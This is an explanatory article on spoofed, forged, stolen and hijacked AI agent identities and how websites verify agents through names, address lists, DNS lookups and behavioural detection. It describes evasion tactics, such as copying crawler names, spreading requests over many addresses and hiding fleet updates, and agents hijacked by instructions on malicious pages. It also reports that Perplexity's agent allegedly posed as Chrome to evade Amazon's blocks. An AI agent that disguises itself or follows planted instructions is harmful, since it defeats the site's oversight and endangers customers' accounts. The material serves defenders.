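# Spoofed and Forged AI Agent Identities, and How to Verify an Agent

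## What an agent's identity consists of and who has to check it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as web requests or file changes. Agents sign in to websites, buy goods and read or edit company records, mostly on someone else's behalf. Whoever runs the website or records system has to decide which agents to admit, based on their identities. An agent's identity is a set of claims about the agent and the evidence for them. An attacker who can fake the claims or the evidence gains access meant for someone else.

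Most of the tools for making this decision date from a time when a visitor was either a person or a program with a fixed routine. They include passwords, accounts for automated programs, lists of trusted network addresses, scores that estimate whether a visitor is a bot, and records of normal activity. Security staff now apply them to agents, which fit neither category.

Suppose that an online shop receives a request to sign in to a customer's account, and a line in the request names the sender as a well-known shopping assistant. The request may be a legitimate one from that assistant. It could also come from a price-harvesting program that copied the line, from a thief trying a stolen password under the assistant's name, or from the real assistant acting on instructions it picked up from a malicious web page. All four requests can look the same to the shop.

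### Five questions about one visitor

The name in the request covers several things the shop might want to know, and each needs separate evidence.

- Which operator runs this agent? The operator is the company or person who runs it, and so the party whom the shop can block or complain to.
- Which running copy is it? The same assistant may be running thousands of times at once, and the shop may need to stop one copy without shutting out every customer who uses the product.
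- What software does it run? This covers the AI model, and also the standing instructions and tools that shape what the model does.
- For whom does it act? The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here supposedly the owner of the account.
- What is it allowed to do? A customer who asked for a price comparison has not necessarily agreed to a purchase.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research, divide non-human identity along similar lines and warn that confusing the types leads to mismatched solutions. Their "model" identity (the trained weights and architecture) and "agent" identity (a configured deployment, with its instructions and tools) both belong to the software question. "Workload" identity identifies one running process. "Delegated" identity records authority that a person or organisation has passed on,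 so it covers both the principal and the permissions. These two are worth distinguishing because an agent can act for the right customer and still do more than the customer wanted. The scheme has no separate type for the operator. This matters little inside a company that runs its own agents, but a good deal to a shop that deals with strangers' agents.

The software question is probably the hardest of the five to answer from outside. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one it describes. Even proof of which model is running would not verify its instructions, and anyone with access to those can change the agent's behaviour without changing the weights.

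No single party has all the information needed to check an agent's identity. The operator knows what software it has deployed, the customer knows what they asked for, and the shop has to act on what the two of them can show. A company whose own staff use agents can check them more easily, because it can choose the software, issue the accounts and read the logs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits its planned project to that easier setting. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources", such as the one visiting the shop, to possible later work. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post that draws on public comments on the concept paper, says that businesses dealing with consumers' agents have little or no control over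 an agent's identity and may struggle to tell an agent from a human.

### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Security engineers divide admitting a visitor into three steps, and Booth and colleagues ask separate questions about agents under each. Identification attaches a name or other identifier to a party, for example by labelling a request to a shop as coming from the shopping assistant. Authentication tests the evidence for that identification. Authorisation determines what the party may do once the shop has accepted who it is, for example view past orders but not change the delivery address.

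A shop that accepts every request bearing the assistant's name, perhaps because blocking a popular product would reduce sales, has identified and authorised the visitor without authenticating anything. A subtler mistake is to authenticate one part of the visitor's identity and assume the rest. A correct password is evidence about the account, but not about the operator or the software.

### Passwords, tokens, signatures and grants

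A credential is data that a party presents to prove its identity. The most familiar kind is the password, a secret that the customer knows and the shop can check. Its weakness is that the customer has to reveal it to use it, and anyone who learns it can use it as well as the customer can.

Companies also create service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. A program that copies the sales database every night might have one, with its own password or key and permission to read that database.

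After a successful sign-in, a server usually gives the visitor's software a token, a piece of data that it sends with later requests so that nobody has to enter the password again. Most tokens are bearer tokens. Under the technical standard for their use, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who holds such a token can use it "without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key". The same is true of API keys, the fixed strings that programs send to use an online service. NIST notes that people often leave both tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

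A public-key signature lets a sender prove that it holds a secret key without sending it, which is called proof of possession. The owner generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. The owner's software uses the private key to compute a signature over a particular message. Anyone who has the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. An eavesdropper who copies a signed message cannot sign a new one, but may be able to send the old one again, known as replay, unless the receiver guards against it. The signature only ties a message to a key, so the shop also needs a trustworthy record of which company owns that key.

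Signatures and tokens often occur together, which causes some confusion. The service that issues a token may sign it so that the shop can confirm where it came from and that its contents have not been altered. If the token is a bearer token, the signature does not show that the party presenting it is the party it was issued to.

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The customer signs in with the shop directly, sees what access the assistant is requesting, and approves some or all of it. This approval is called an OAuth grant, and it addresses two of the five questions, for whom the agent acts and what it may do. The shop's authorisation server then issues the assistant a token limited to what the customer approved, such as reading the order history. By default this is again a bearer token, though extensions can tie it to a private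 key.

### What legacy tools assume

Tools that watch for misuse depend on expectations about how the normal holders of these credentials, human users and service accounts, behave, but agents fit neither pattern. *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela's article for the security training organisation SANS, describes both. A human user keeps a schedule, has a rhythm of work and is subject to physical limits. A service account is even more predictable, usually with one function, one timing pattern and a small set of calls from the same few addresses.

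| Assumption | Why it mostly held | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A stable name | A person or service kept one identity for years | Runs as many copies at once, some of which exist for a single task |
| A fixed job | A backup program makes the same few calls every night | Chooses its own steps, and may choose differently when given the same instruction again |
| Human speed, or a program's regularity | People type slowly and sleep; scheduled programs keep to a timetable | Works at machine speed, at any hour, in no set pattern |
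| One user per account | One login pointed to one responsible person | Signs in as its user, or shares a key with other agents |

The last row describes ordinary practice as well as abuse. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When ten agents share a key, a log entry shows only that one of them acted, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

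The other assumptions fail worse for some agents than for others. Valenzuela, whose research team works at the security company Arctic Wolf, still advises companies to record each agent's normal request volume, timing and destinations, and to investigate departures from them. This is sensible for an agent with a narrow, documented job. It would probably help the shop much less, because the shop doesn't know the operators of the agents that visit it, and the agents' errands differ from one customer to the next.

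Otsuka and colleagues and NIST disagree about how much identity systems have to change for agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending systems built for humans will not work, partly because a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. NIST holds that most of the problems are old ones, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, and that existing standards are the foundation to build on. NIST seems to have the better case on authentication. Credentials never guaranteed the conduct of human employees either, and Otsuka and colleagues' own survey finds that authentication is the most mature part of the field. Their objection is stronger when an agent passes its authority on to further agents, because they find no deployed standard for checking the whole chain.

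### Four ways an identity check fails

Spoofing is presenting a false identity that the receiver accepts without proof. In the shop's case, the impostor copies the assistant's name into the user-agent string, a free-text field that web clients use to identify themselves. The impostor doesn't have to break any protection because the shop doesn't check the name. The remedy is to require evidence of identity.

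Forging goes further and produces a false credential that passes the receiver's check. The attacker needs either a flaw in the check or the means to make credentials. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST report, gives the 2020 SolarWinds compromise as an example. The intruders generated their own sign-in statements, which tell an application that a user has already logged in, and so bypassed the requirement for a second proof of identity.

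A stolen credential is still genuine, so a copied bearer token passes every check of its contents. The defender therefore has to tie tokens to keys, keep their lifetimes short, or detect when a token is used somewhere unexpected.

A hijacked agent rightfully holds a genuine credential but follows an attacker's instructions. Valenzuela observes that such an agent can present a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal-looking address. Better authentication does not help, because the agent already authenticates correctly.

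The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on AI systems under 19 attacker objectives, one of which covers masquerading and includes two methods. "Identity obfuscation" means manipulating how an agent's or user's identity appears in order to evade detection, tracking or access controls. "Trusted agent spoofing" means posing as a legitimate agent or registered service so that others will trust what it sends.

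The distinction is useful to the shop because each case needs a different defence. If the real assistant signs its requests, the shop can spot an impostor who lacks the key. A visitor who is hiding doesn't claim to be the assistant, so there is no signature to check. The shop must either judge that visitor by its behaviour or refuse everyone who arrives without proof, including ordinary customers.

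Chang and colleagues do not apply their own distinctions very strictly. Their example of obfuscation is an attacker who alters an agent's metadata to claim an administrator's identity and reach restricted data, which looks much more like posing than hiding. They also list faked cryptographic signatures under spoofing, although a faked signature that passes a check is a forgery. They put token theft under sabotage, credential theft under privilege compromise, and hijacking under its own objective. Sorting attacks by the attacker's aim makes sense for planning tests, but a defender needs to know during an incident which check failed, because that determines what to repair.

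### Three borderline cases

A single incident can involve both theft and forgery. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an intrusion in which foreign attackers stole a cloud provider's signing key and used it to forge tokens that opened the email of several US agencies, taking more than 60,000 messages from one of them. A provider can cancel a single stolen token, but after the theft of a signing key it has to withdraw the key and distrust everything the key has signed. In this intrusion, faulty validation on the receiving side also let the forged tokens into government systems, although the key should have worked only for the provider's commercial customers.

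Suppose a customer types his own password into a shopping assistant and asks it to reorder some coffee. Nobody has stolen or forged anything, and the agent is doing what its principal wants, but the shop will record that the customer signed in personally. NIST treats this practice as impersonation of the user and says that it has quickly become common. It fits none of the four failures well. The password correctly identifies the account but not the operator, the copy or the software. It also lets the assistant do everything the customer can, because a password carries no limits. The practical harm is that a thief with the same password now looks much like a legitimate assistant.

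The remaining case, a real assistant that looks like an ordinary browser, has reached the courts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional shopping agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging in part that Perplexity failed to disclose when the agent was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages as any browser does. The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate next but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

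Comet does not use another company's name, so it is not posing as a trusted agent in Cisco's sense. It comes closer to hiding, but Cisco's definition requires an aim of evading detection or controls. Comet behaves like a browser because it is one, so it does not obviously have that aim. The principal is also genuine, because the account belongs to the customer, who asked for the purchase. However, the shop has no sign that an agent is present or whose it is.

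In August 2026 a US federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's agent out of Amazon accounts. It held that under the hacking statutes the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, but it has to detect an agent before it can enforce them.

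## Checking a web visitor's stated name and network address

Websites had to tell genuine automated visitors from impostors long before AI agents existed. Search engines use crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, and most site owners want to admit Google's crawler, Googlebot, so that people can find their pages through Google. Impostors copied Googlebot's name, and site owners began to use three checks. They compare the name in the request with a list of welcome names, the sender's network address with a list the operator publishes, or the domain name registered for that address with the operator's own domain. Sites now use the same checks on AI crawlers, which collect text for training models or answering questions, and on agents like the shop's supposed assistant. At best, the checks establish which operator runs the visitor, which is one of the shop's five questions.

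### The user-agent string

The quickest check is to search the user-agent string for a familiar name, such as Googlebot or ClaudeBot (Anthropic's crawler). This takes one text comparison per request and needs no outside data, but a match doesn't prove who sent the request, because the sender writes the string. Gary Illyes, who spent years on Google's crawler team, said in a podcast of 28 October 2026 that it would take him about half a minute to write a program that impersonates Googlebot (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*).

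Reading the string more closely catches only careless impostors. In the summer of 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning traffic on the internet, recorded impostors whose ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's exactly. The same software made mistakes with other names. It used two Amazon names in a form that Amazon does not document, and in 263,849 sessions it identified itself as "Google-Extended", a term site owners use in their crawling rules to opt out of AI training. No Google crawler uses that name. A site can safely refuse visitors that make such mistakes, but a correct string is not evidence that a visitor is genuine.

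### Published address ranges

A visitor's IP address, the number that identifies its connection on the network, is harder to fake than its name. The site sends its replies to that address, so a visitor that gave someone else's address would never receive them and could not complete a sign-in. Many operators therefore publish the ranges of addresses their crawlers use. The site downloads the list for the name the visitor gave and checks whether the visitor's address is in it.

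Google did not publish a list of Googlebot's addresses until November 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Google* (2021). Cutts (2006), in *How to verify Googlebot*, had explained that some site owners wrote the crawler's addresses into their own programs, and that alerting them all when the addresses changed had been "a real hassle". Illyes now calls the address "the most valuable" of the three signals, because Google, Apple, Bing and OpenAI all publish their ranges.

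GreyNoise's data support him. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, visitors using six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity came from the same 824 addresses, none of which was on any of the four companies' lists. Over the same period, thousands of sessions using the ClaudeBot name did come from Anthropic's published addresses. The 824 addresses were spread over 795 networks, so blocking whole networks would have achieved little.

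The main drawback is upkeep. OpenAI has a separate address list for each of its three crawler names, and Google divides its addresses among ordinary crawlers, special-purpose crawlers and programs that fetch a page when a user asks for it. A site has to match each name to the right list and keep downloading new copies. GreyNoise warns that a site using an old copy will raise alerts about the real crawler.

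Even an up-to-date list may be incomplete. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks suspicious traffic, noticed visitors that behaved just like OpenAI's crawler but came from addresses next to OpenAI's published ranges, and concluded that they were OpenAI's too. A site that applied the list strictly would have blocked them.

Applying the address check loosely is riskier. Some security teams check only that a visitor comes from the right cloud company's network, and HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) describes impostors who get past this check. HUMAN, which sells bot detection, studied ChatGPT-User, the name that OpenAI's software gives when it fetches a page for someone using ChatGPT. All the verified requests and nearly all the fakes came from one Microsoft cloud network that serves many other customers. Some fakes came from just outside OpenAI's address ranges, including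 more than 14,000 requests from a single address.

Different parties can also share a published address. One of Google's lists covers machines that fetch pages for other companies' websites hosted on its cloud, such as a site that collects news feeds for its readers. A match with that list shows that the request came through Google's equipment, but any of Google's customers may have wanted the page.

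### Reverse DNS with a forward lookup

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory. Its usual job is to turn a name into an address, but it also holds reverse records, which lead from an address to a name. Cutts recommended using both directions:

1. Look up the name registered for the visitor's address. For 66.249.66.1, this is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. Check that the name belongs to the operator's domain, here googlebot.com.
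3. Look up the address registered for that name.
4. Check that it is the address the request came from.

The first two steps are not enough, because whoever controls an address can usually enter any name in its reverse record, including one that ends in googlebot.com. Only Google can create the record that maps a googlebot.com name to an address, so an impostor with a false reverse record fails at the fourth step.

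With this method, the site doesn't need to keep a list of addresses, because Google updates the records when it moves its crawler. But each unfamiliar address requires two lookups, which delay the visitor if the site waits for the result before responding. Google suggests the method for one-off checks and recommends matching against address lists for large volumes.

The result is harder to interpret for rented cloud machines, because by default their reverse records usually carry a name that belongs to the cloud provider, whoever the tenant is. Sometimes that name is enough to expose an impostor. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an attacker who visited a set of decoy servers in August and September 2026, often claiming to be GrokBot, the crawler of the AI company xAI. The attacker used rented Google Cloud machines, whose registered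 names end in googleusercontent.com, which is not xAI's domain, so a single lookup was enough to refute the claim.

The same machines could have posed as Google more successfully. Google's instructions accept names ending in googleusercontent.com because the machines that fetch pages for its cloud customers have such names. A site that checks only the ending may therefore mistake a rented Google Cloud machine for one of Google's own crawlers. The forward lookup would probably not catch the mistake, because Google maintains both records. A site can avoid this by checking for the narrower pattern that Google documents for each type of visitor. Googlebot's names, for example, always end in googlebot.com.

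### The shop's assistant and its impostor

Suppose the real shopping assistant runs on machines its operator rents from a large cloud provider, and the operator publishes the machines' addresses. The impostor rents a machine from the same provider. The operator and the impostor have both left the provider's default names in the reverse DNS records, and the shop last downloaded the address list a month ago.

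| Visitor | Check of the name | Check of the address list | Reverse and forward DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real assistant, on a machine it has used for a year | Admitted | Admitted | Wrongly refused |
| Real assistant, on a machine added last week | Admitted | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refused |
| Impostor, at an address next to the assistant's | Wrongly admitted | Refused | Refused |
| Impostor, on a machine the assistant's operator gave up last week | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly admitted | Refused |

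The last row can occur because cloud providers reassign addresses that customers give up. An impostor can't normally choose which address it gets, so this takes some luck. Downloading the list every day shortens the period of risk if the operator promptly removes addresses it has given up.

In the table, the DNS check wrongly admits no one, but only because it refuses everyone. Many cloud providers let customers replace the default name with one in their own domain. If the assistant's operator did this, the shop could admit the real assistant on both old and new machines. Otherwise, the shop might try to stop the wrongful refusals by accepting any address that belongs to the cloud provider, but that would admit all four visitors.

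### How much traffic comes from impostors

An attack much like the one the shop fears took place in October 2026. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, so every visit went to the sign-in page, and every one returned an error. The figures come from Cequence, a company that sells bot detection. It counted about one and a half times as many visits in this attack as genuine agent visits across five industries in the same week. On a single site, then, most of the traffic under an agent's name can be false. The comparison doesn't show that fake agents outnumber real ones across the web, because it sets one site under heavy attack against a limited sample.

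Most of the other impostors on record were searching for passwords and keys that site owners had left exposed. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor who posed as 32 different AI bots and hunted for credentials at 48% of the affected organisations. In *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, published on 28 October, Ahmed (2026) describes what appears to be the same scanner, whose false names included those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than 6 million requests that posed as AI crawlers to look for private files. Fastly, too, sells tools for blocking such traffic.

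Much of this activity seems to date from August 2026 or later. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which tracks automated visitors to more than 5,000 websites, counts a visit as spoofed if it claims a recognised name but fails the check that the name's owner supports. According to a Russian news report on the index's figures, *Выдает себя за ChatGPT, а сам ищет пароли на вашем сайте* (Antipov, 2026), the use of false names rose sharply in early August, and the most active false names at times approached 1.4% of all traffic. Known Agents, GreyNoise, Fastly and Cequence may well have observed some of the same scanners from different places, so adding their counts together could count those scanners more than once.

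Estimates of how often a visitor's stated name is false vary widely. HUMAN examined two weeks of traffic to its customers' sites in July 2025 and found that 5.7% of the requests using any of 16 AI crawler names were fake. The rate was about one in six for ChatGPT-User and under 1% for Perplexity's names combined. DataDome, a competitor, reported in March 2026 that PerplexityBot had the highest rate of any agent, at nearly 2.4%, so DataDome's rate for ChatGPT-User must have been far below HUMAN's.

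The two companies protect different sites and measured at different times, which may explain the gap. HUMAN may also have counted some genuine visitors from unlisted addresses as fakes, because it relied on operators' published information. Its data give some reason to doubt this, since the suspect ChatGPT-User requests held steady at about 2 million a day while the verified ones moved between roughly 9 and 12 million. If the suspect requests had come from machines that OpenAI forgot to list, they should have risen and fallen with the verified ones.

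### Why attackers want these names

Sites made the names of AI agents valuable by treating those agents better than unknown visitors. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* describes the pressure businesses feel to give AI agents broad access in order to stay visible in a new sales channel. Cequence says that a site crawlers can't read won't appear in the answers AI assistants give to potential customers. Many sites respond by exempting well-known names from request limits and bot checks. If a site checks only the name, anyone who copies it can get the exemption, and DataDome estimates that 80% of sites do not verify agents' identities. Radware, DataDome and Cequence all sell products for this problem, but the incentive they describe does not depend on their figures.

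HUMAN suspects that attackers favour names like ChatGPT-User because sites tend to trust software that fetches pages for a person, and because that software's irregular traffic makes a fake harder to spot.

Some attackers use false names to make one busy scanner look like many visitors making few requests each, which works on sites that count requests per name. One attacker that hrbrmstr observed used between 43 and 473 names in each run, mixing AI crawlers with outdated browsers. Removing exemptions would not stop this tactic, but request limits that ignore the stated name would make it less useful.

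Exempting shopping agents is riskier than exempting crawlers. A crawler only needs to read public pages, so a site that exempts a fake crawler loses some content and server capacity. A shopping agent may also need the sign-in and payment pages. In a Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October 2026, about one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account.

### Where these checks still help

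The user-agent string is still useful with honest visitors. The shop can use it to count visits, apply its published crawling rules and choose which address list to check. The shop should grant any privilege that comes with the name only if the visitor's address passes that check.

An exact match with a current list is reasonable evidence of who operates a crawler, and is enough to let it read product pages faster than an unknown visitor could. If the match fails, the shop should withdraw that privilege and can treat the crawler like any other unknown visitor. It need not block the crawler, because the list may be incomplete. The DNS check is most useful afterwards, for finding out whether a suspicious request in the logs really came from Google.

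When an agent signs in to a customer's account, the shop needs to check more than the agent's stated name and network address. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies that agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. A request from a genuine OpenAI address may therefore come from the account's owner or from a thief who has given the agent a stolen password. Google and OpenAI have begun to sign some of their agents' requests, which ties a request to the operator's key as well as to an address, but a thief can direct a signed agent too. An agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser gives the shop no agent name to check.

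## Recognising agents by their behaviour when they give no reliable name

Behavioural detection classifies visitors by what they do on a site and how they do it, rather than by the name they give. Even a visitor that presents itself as an ordinary browser has to request pages at some speed, fill in forms and sign in to an account.

Shops used behavioural detection against bots long before AI agents existed, and they could usually treat a program that hid among human customers as hostile. They can no longer assume this, because a customer's own assistant may hide there too. The shop in the example now has to find out whether software is controlling a session and, separately, whether the session is likely to do harm. The older tools mostly help with the first question.

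### Rules and rate limits

A fixed rule blocks or slows any visitor that fits a description written in advance, such as ten failed sign-ins in an hour. The most common kind is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests from one source over a given period. Rules take little computing power and are easy to explain to a customer who complains. But the site has to decide what counts as one source, usually a network address, an account or a stated name. An agent that spreads its requests over many addresses can stay under the limit at each one.

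DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* describes a small test from December 2025, in which the company asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to fetch one page from a website set up for the test. The site received 16 requests from 12 addresses, and none of them included Grok's name. Some identified the browser as one of three versions of Chrome on a Mac, and others as Safari on an iPhone. Seven requests arrived within one second from three addresses, so a limit on requests per address would have counted an average of just over two from each. Six of the 11 addresses DataDome lists belong to home or mobile internet providers, so a shop that blocked those providers would also block customers.

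DataDome thinks that Grok spreads its requests so that some get through if a site blocks the others, but it is guessing at the motive from a single prompt. Scanners also visit new websites uninvited, so some of the 16 requests may have been unrelated to Grok. The seven fast requests were not hard to catch. They named a common programming library instead of a browser, and their three addresses were consecutive, so a limit on the whole block of addresses would have counted all seven together.

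### Browser fingerprints

Many sites try to recognise the device as well as the address. A script on the page reads details such as the browser version, screen size, time zone and how the graphics hardware draws a test image, and the site combines them into a browser fingerprint. Fingerprints can link visits from different addresses. They can also expose a false claim, for example when a supposed iPhone has a desktop computer's graphics card.

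An agent that operates a real browser makes no false claim that its fingerprint could expose. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that an agent built into a browser uses the same links, buttons and form fields as its user, so it works on a site whether or not the site's owner wants it to. If the browser runs on the customer's own computer, as Perplexity's Comet does, its fingerprint is the one the shop already associates with that customer.

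If the browser runs in the operator's data centre, hundreds of sessions may share one fingerprint. That looks suspicious, but the same thing happens in an office where every employee has the same model of laptop.

### Bot scores

A bot score combines many weak signals into one number that estimates how likely a visitor is to be automated. An IP address in a data centre, an unusual fingerprint, or a form filled in without any mouse movement might raise the score. Developers typically weight the signals by training the detector on past traffic labelled as human or automated. The site then chooses a threshold and challenges or blocks every visitor that scores above it.

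Attackers can stay below the bot-detection threshold by making each session look a little more ordinary. Pogorelec cites Cequence data from one global consumer brand, where behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised sign-in attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, so a site that relied on the score alone would have let through more than 90,000 attempts a day.

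Cequence sells the kind of analysis that did better here, and the comparison covers only attempts that this analysis caught. It therefore leaves out attempts that both methods missed and any customers the analysis blocked by mistake. The gap is still plausible, because a single session can look human by every measure in a score and yet be one of thousands that each try a different stolen password. Cequence advises sites to look at what sessions do and how they turn out. Visits that go only to the sign-in page and fail every time, like those of the marketplace impostor, are abusive whatever name they give.

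Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attempts but also block more of the assistants that customers have sent. The score estimates whether a visitor is automated, which is no longer a fair indicator of hostility.

### Activity baselines

An activity baseline records what is normal for one account, such as when the customer shops, which devices they use and how much they spend. The shop investigates departures from it, such as a night-time sign-in from a new country followed by a change of delivery address. Because the shop is comparing the account with its own past, it can catch a thief whose session looks human.

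The shop can't compare an agent's activity with past behaviour if the account is new or has only been used by a person. When a customer first uses an assistant that runs in a data centre, the device, location, hour and speed may all change at once, as they may when someone steals the account. Collecting more history does not fully solve the problem, because an agent may do the same task differently each time. If the shop broadens what it counts as normal until the assistant stops triggering alarms, it is also more likely to miss a thief.

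An agent in the customer's own browser causes the opposite problem. It uses the customer's usual device and address, so a comparison with the baseline may show nothing unusual even if the agent has started following an attacker's instructions.

### How a browser update exposed an agent

An agent that passes for a customer in any one session may still stand out when many sessions are viewed together. Pogorelec describes a case at a large telecom carrier in September 2026. A new stream of automated traffic appeared on the carrier's sites the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000.

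The agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in to accounts and completed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. It then reviewed bills, checked whether old devices qualified for trade-in and put new ones in shopping carts.

The speed of a browser update exposed the suspect traffic. When a new version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it because their computers update at different times. In the suspect traffic, the new version's share rose from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of browsers in a data centre.

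Finding this clue required comparing many sessions over several days, so it could not have helped the carrier decide about the agent's first sign-in. Cequence must also have had some other way to separate the stream from customers' traffic before it could measure the 98%. An operator could remove the clue by spreading its updates over two weeks. An agent that runs in customers' own browsers would probably never produce it, because those browsers update one by one.

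The jump was good evidence that a single operator ran the browsers, but it could not show that each customer had sent the agent. The completed second step is some evidence that they had, because a thief with only a stolen password would usually fail it. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. This seems sensible, because blocking the agent would have cut off customers for using a new product and given its operator a reason to hide it better.

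### Attackers who change tactics

Attackers who are blocked tend to change whatever they think gave them away. In June 2026, Cequence (2026) described a group that discussed its attempts openly in forums and code repositories. Its members changed the browser names and other details in their software's requests, publishing sixteen revisions in 48 hours. They then moved to different hosting because they blamed their network addresses, and finally switched to controlling a real browser. By Cequence's account, every change failed because none affected the underlying behaviour.

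This example makes detection look somewhat easier than it is. These attackers published their theories where anyone could read them, and a company that sells detection has little reason to write about attackers who got past it. Still, the example shows why behaviour is harder to fake than a name or an address. An attacker can take a new name for free and get a new address cheaply, but its program still has to try stolen passwords to find out which ones work.

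An agent is harder to detect by its behaviour when the thief using it already has the right password. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* predicts that hostile agents will follow the same paths through a site as normal customers. A thief's agent might browse for a while, compare two products and put one in the cart, and only the delivery address would be unusual.

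### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose the shop buys a detector that catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The shop receives a million sessions, of which 1% are hostile.

- Of the 10,000 hostile sessions, the detector flags 9,900 and misses 100.
- Of the 990,000 honest sessions, it wrongly flags 1%, which is also 9,900.

The shop gets 19,800 alarms, and half of them are false. The detector classifies 99% of sessions correctly, but honest sessions outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so the 1% of honest sessions it misclassifies produce as many alarms as the hostile sessions it catches.

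In general, let *p* be the hostile share of sessions, *c* the share of hostile sessions that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest sessions that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only one session in a thousand is hostile, the same detector produces 9,990 false alarms and 990 true ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. A shop can therefore learn little from a vendor's detection rate about how many customers the product will inconvenience. It also needs the rate of wrong flags and a rough idea of how much of its own traffic is hostile.

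### Keeping checks for payments and account changes

Cequence recommends that sites save extra checks and tight rate limits for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. Most agent visits would then meet no obstacle, since 85% of those in Cequence's October sample involved only reading pages or comparing products. The sample may make agents look more harmless than they are, because it excludes agents that Cequence mistook for people.

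The same detector could instead run on the same million sessions only when a session reaches one of these sensitive steps. We assume that 15% of honest sessions do, roughly the share of agent visits in Cequence's sample that went beyond reading and comparing. The outcome then depends on how many hostile sessions get that far.

| When the detector runs | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
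|---|---|---|---|
| In every session | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| At sensitive steps, which all hostile sessions reach | 1,485 | 9,900 | 13% |
| At sensitive steps, which half of hostile sessions reach | 1,485 | 4,950 | 23% |
| At sensitive steps, which 15% of hostile sessions reach | 1,485 | 1,485 | 50% |

False alarms fall by 85% in each of the last three rows because the shop tests fewer honest sessions. Each alarm becomes more likely to be correct only if hostile sessions are more likely than honest ones to reach a sensitive step. That should be true of thieves who want to spend a customer's money, but not of programs that copy prices, which never need to pay for anything. The shop therefore has to tolerate some copying or slow it down with rate limits.

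A thief who signs in to a stolen account can read the customer's address and order history without opening a payment page. The shop could reduce this risk by also treating a sign-in from an unfamiliar device as a sensitive step, but this would cause more false alarms when customers first try an assistant.

The shop can also reduce the harm from each false alarm by asking for confirmation instead of blocking the session. Asking for a code may not be enough, since the telecom agent completed multi-factor authentication. A correct code shows that the agent could obtain it, perhaps because the customer typed it in at the start of the errand. Approval of a message sent to the customer's phone, stating the amount and delivery address, is better evidence of consent to that purchase, though some customers will approve the message without reading it.

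### Whether a user's agent must declare itself

A shop would have to guess much less if honest agents declared themselves. Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that didn't. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and bar them from the private parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

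In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its efforts to identify Comet. Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability* reports that the letter alleged Perplexity had identified the agent as Google Chrome and had released a new version of Comet to get around a block. The new version would be the stronger evidence of evasion, because Comet is a browser built on the same open-source code as Chrome and could have a Chrome-like name for innocent reasons.

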